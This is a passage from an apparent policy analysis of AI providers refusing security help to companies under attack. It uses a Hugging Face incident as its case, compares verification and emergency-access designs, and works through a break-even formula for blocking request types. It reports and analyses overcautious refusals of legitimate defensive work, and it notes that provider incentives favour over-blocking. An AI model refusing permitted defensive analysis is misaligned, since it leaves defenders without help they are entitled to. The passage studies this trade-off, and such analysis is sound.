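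**Monday, 10 a.m.** The company may now hear from Anthropic, if the two-day target includes weekends.

Preparation matters more than the choice of design. Five of the six designs can provide help within minutes if the company has arranged them in advance, and the sixth, a response firm, needs perhaps an hour. For a company that has arranged nothing, proof of control would be quickest, but no provider offers it for this purpose. Emergency access would help such a company only if the provider accepted unregistered users, whom it has the least reason to trust.

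On the real weekend, the response began about two days later, and no form of access would have helped Hugging Face while nobody knew about the attack. If the company had applied for verification on Monday 13 July and the process had taken two days, it would have been approved on Wednesday. By Thursday it could already describe the analysis it had finished with GLM-5.2. Switching models was therefore sensible, even compared with an application that went well.

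A provider could improve matters quickly by combining advance registration with emergency access limited to analysing artefacts. That would address the refusals Hugging Face described without opening exploit development to anyone who claims to be under attack. Victims would still need an open-weight model for outages and requests the emergency access excludes.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

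A provider also has to decide when the benefit of blocking a type of request justifies the harm to defenders. The calculation below extends the earlier one about refusing a single request. Its numbers are invented to show how the result changes.

Let *p* be the share of people making the request who are malicious, and *H* the average harm that a malicious person does with the answer. A block prevents only a share *a* of that harm, because some attackers get the same help elsewhere. On the other side, *d* is the share of defenders with no fallback, and *C* is the average loss to each of them when the model refuses. Blocking pays if

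*p* · *a* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *d* · *C*

| Example | *p* | *a* | *d* | Blocking pays if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49*C* |
| Most attackers can go elsewhere | 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 245*C* |
| Verified users | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 999*C* |
| Most defenders have a fallback | 2% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.9*C* |

In the first example, *a* and *d* are equal and cancel out, so the threshold of 49 is the ratio of honest users to malicious ones, 98 to 2. If a refusal costs a defender $10,000, blocking is worthwhile when the average malicious user would do more than $490,000 of harm.

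The second example quantifies the asymmetry argument. Attackers can replace the model more easily than defenders can, so the harm has to be five times as large to justify the same block. The ratio *d*/*a* measures this asymmetry. In practice, *d* and *a* are linked, because a good open-weight model gives both sides an alternative.

Verification raises the threshold for blocking to 999*C* by removing most malicious users, while the fallback in the last example lowers it. If 95% of defenders had a tested fallback, a strict filter would do them little damage, so blocking would be justified at a much lower level of harm. Advising defenders to keep an open-weight model ready therefore strengthens the case for strict filters on hosted models, as long as defenders follow the advice.

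The formula's greatest weakness is that it averages harm. Suppose one malicious user in 10,000 caused a disaster worth ten million times *C*. That alone would add 1,000*C* to the average, enough to justify blocking even verified users. Nobody can estimate such a rare event well from past cases, so two reasonable people could enter different figures and reach opposite conclusions.

It also treats the share of malicious users as fixed, although attackers look for accounts with fewer restrictions. If account theft raised *p* among verified users from 0.1% to 1%, the threshold would fall from 999*C* to 99*C*. A thief using an account with access to a stronger model might also do more harm than an ordinary malicious user, which would raise *H*. A provider that relaxes refusals for verified users without protecting their accounts could lose much of the benefit of verifying them.

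A single calculation cannot cover every request either. Explaining malware already on a victim's server usually adds little to an attacker's abilities, while a working exploit for an unpatched flaw may add a great deal. *C* also rises during a live incident. The provider bears little of that loss but could take much of the blame for an attack its model helped carry out, so it has an incentive to block more requests than it would under the formula.
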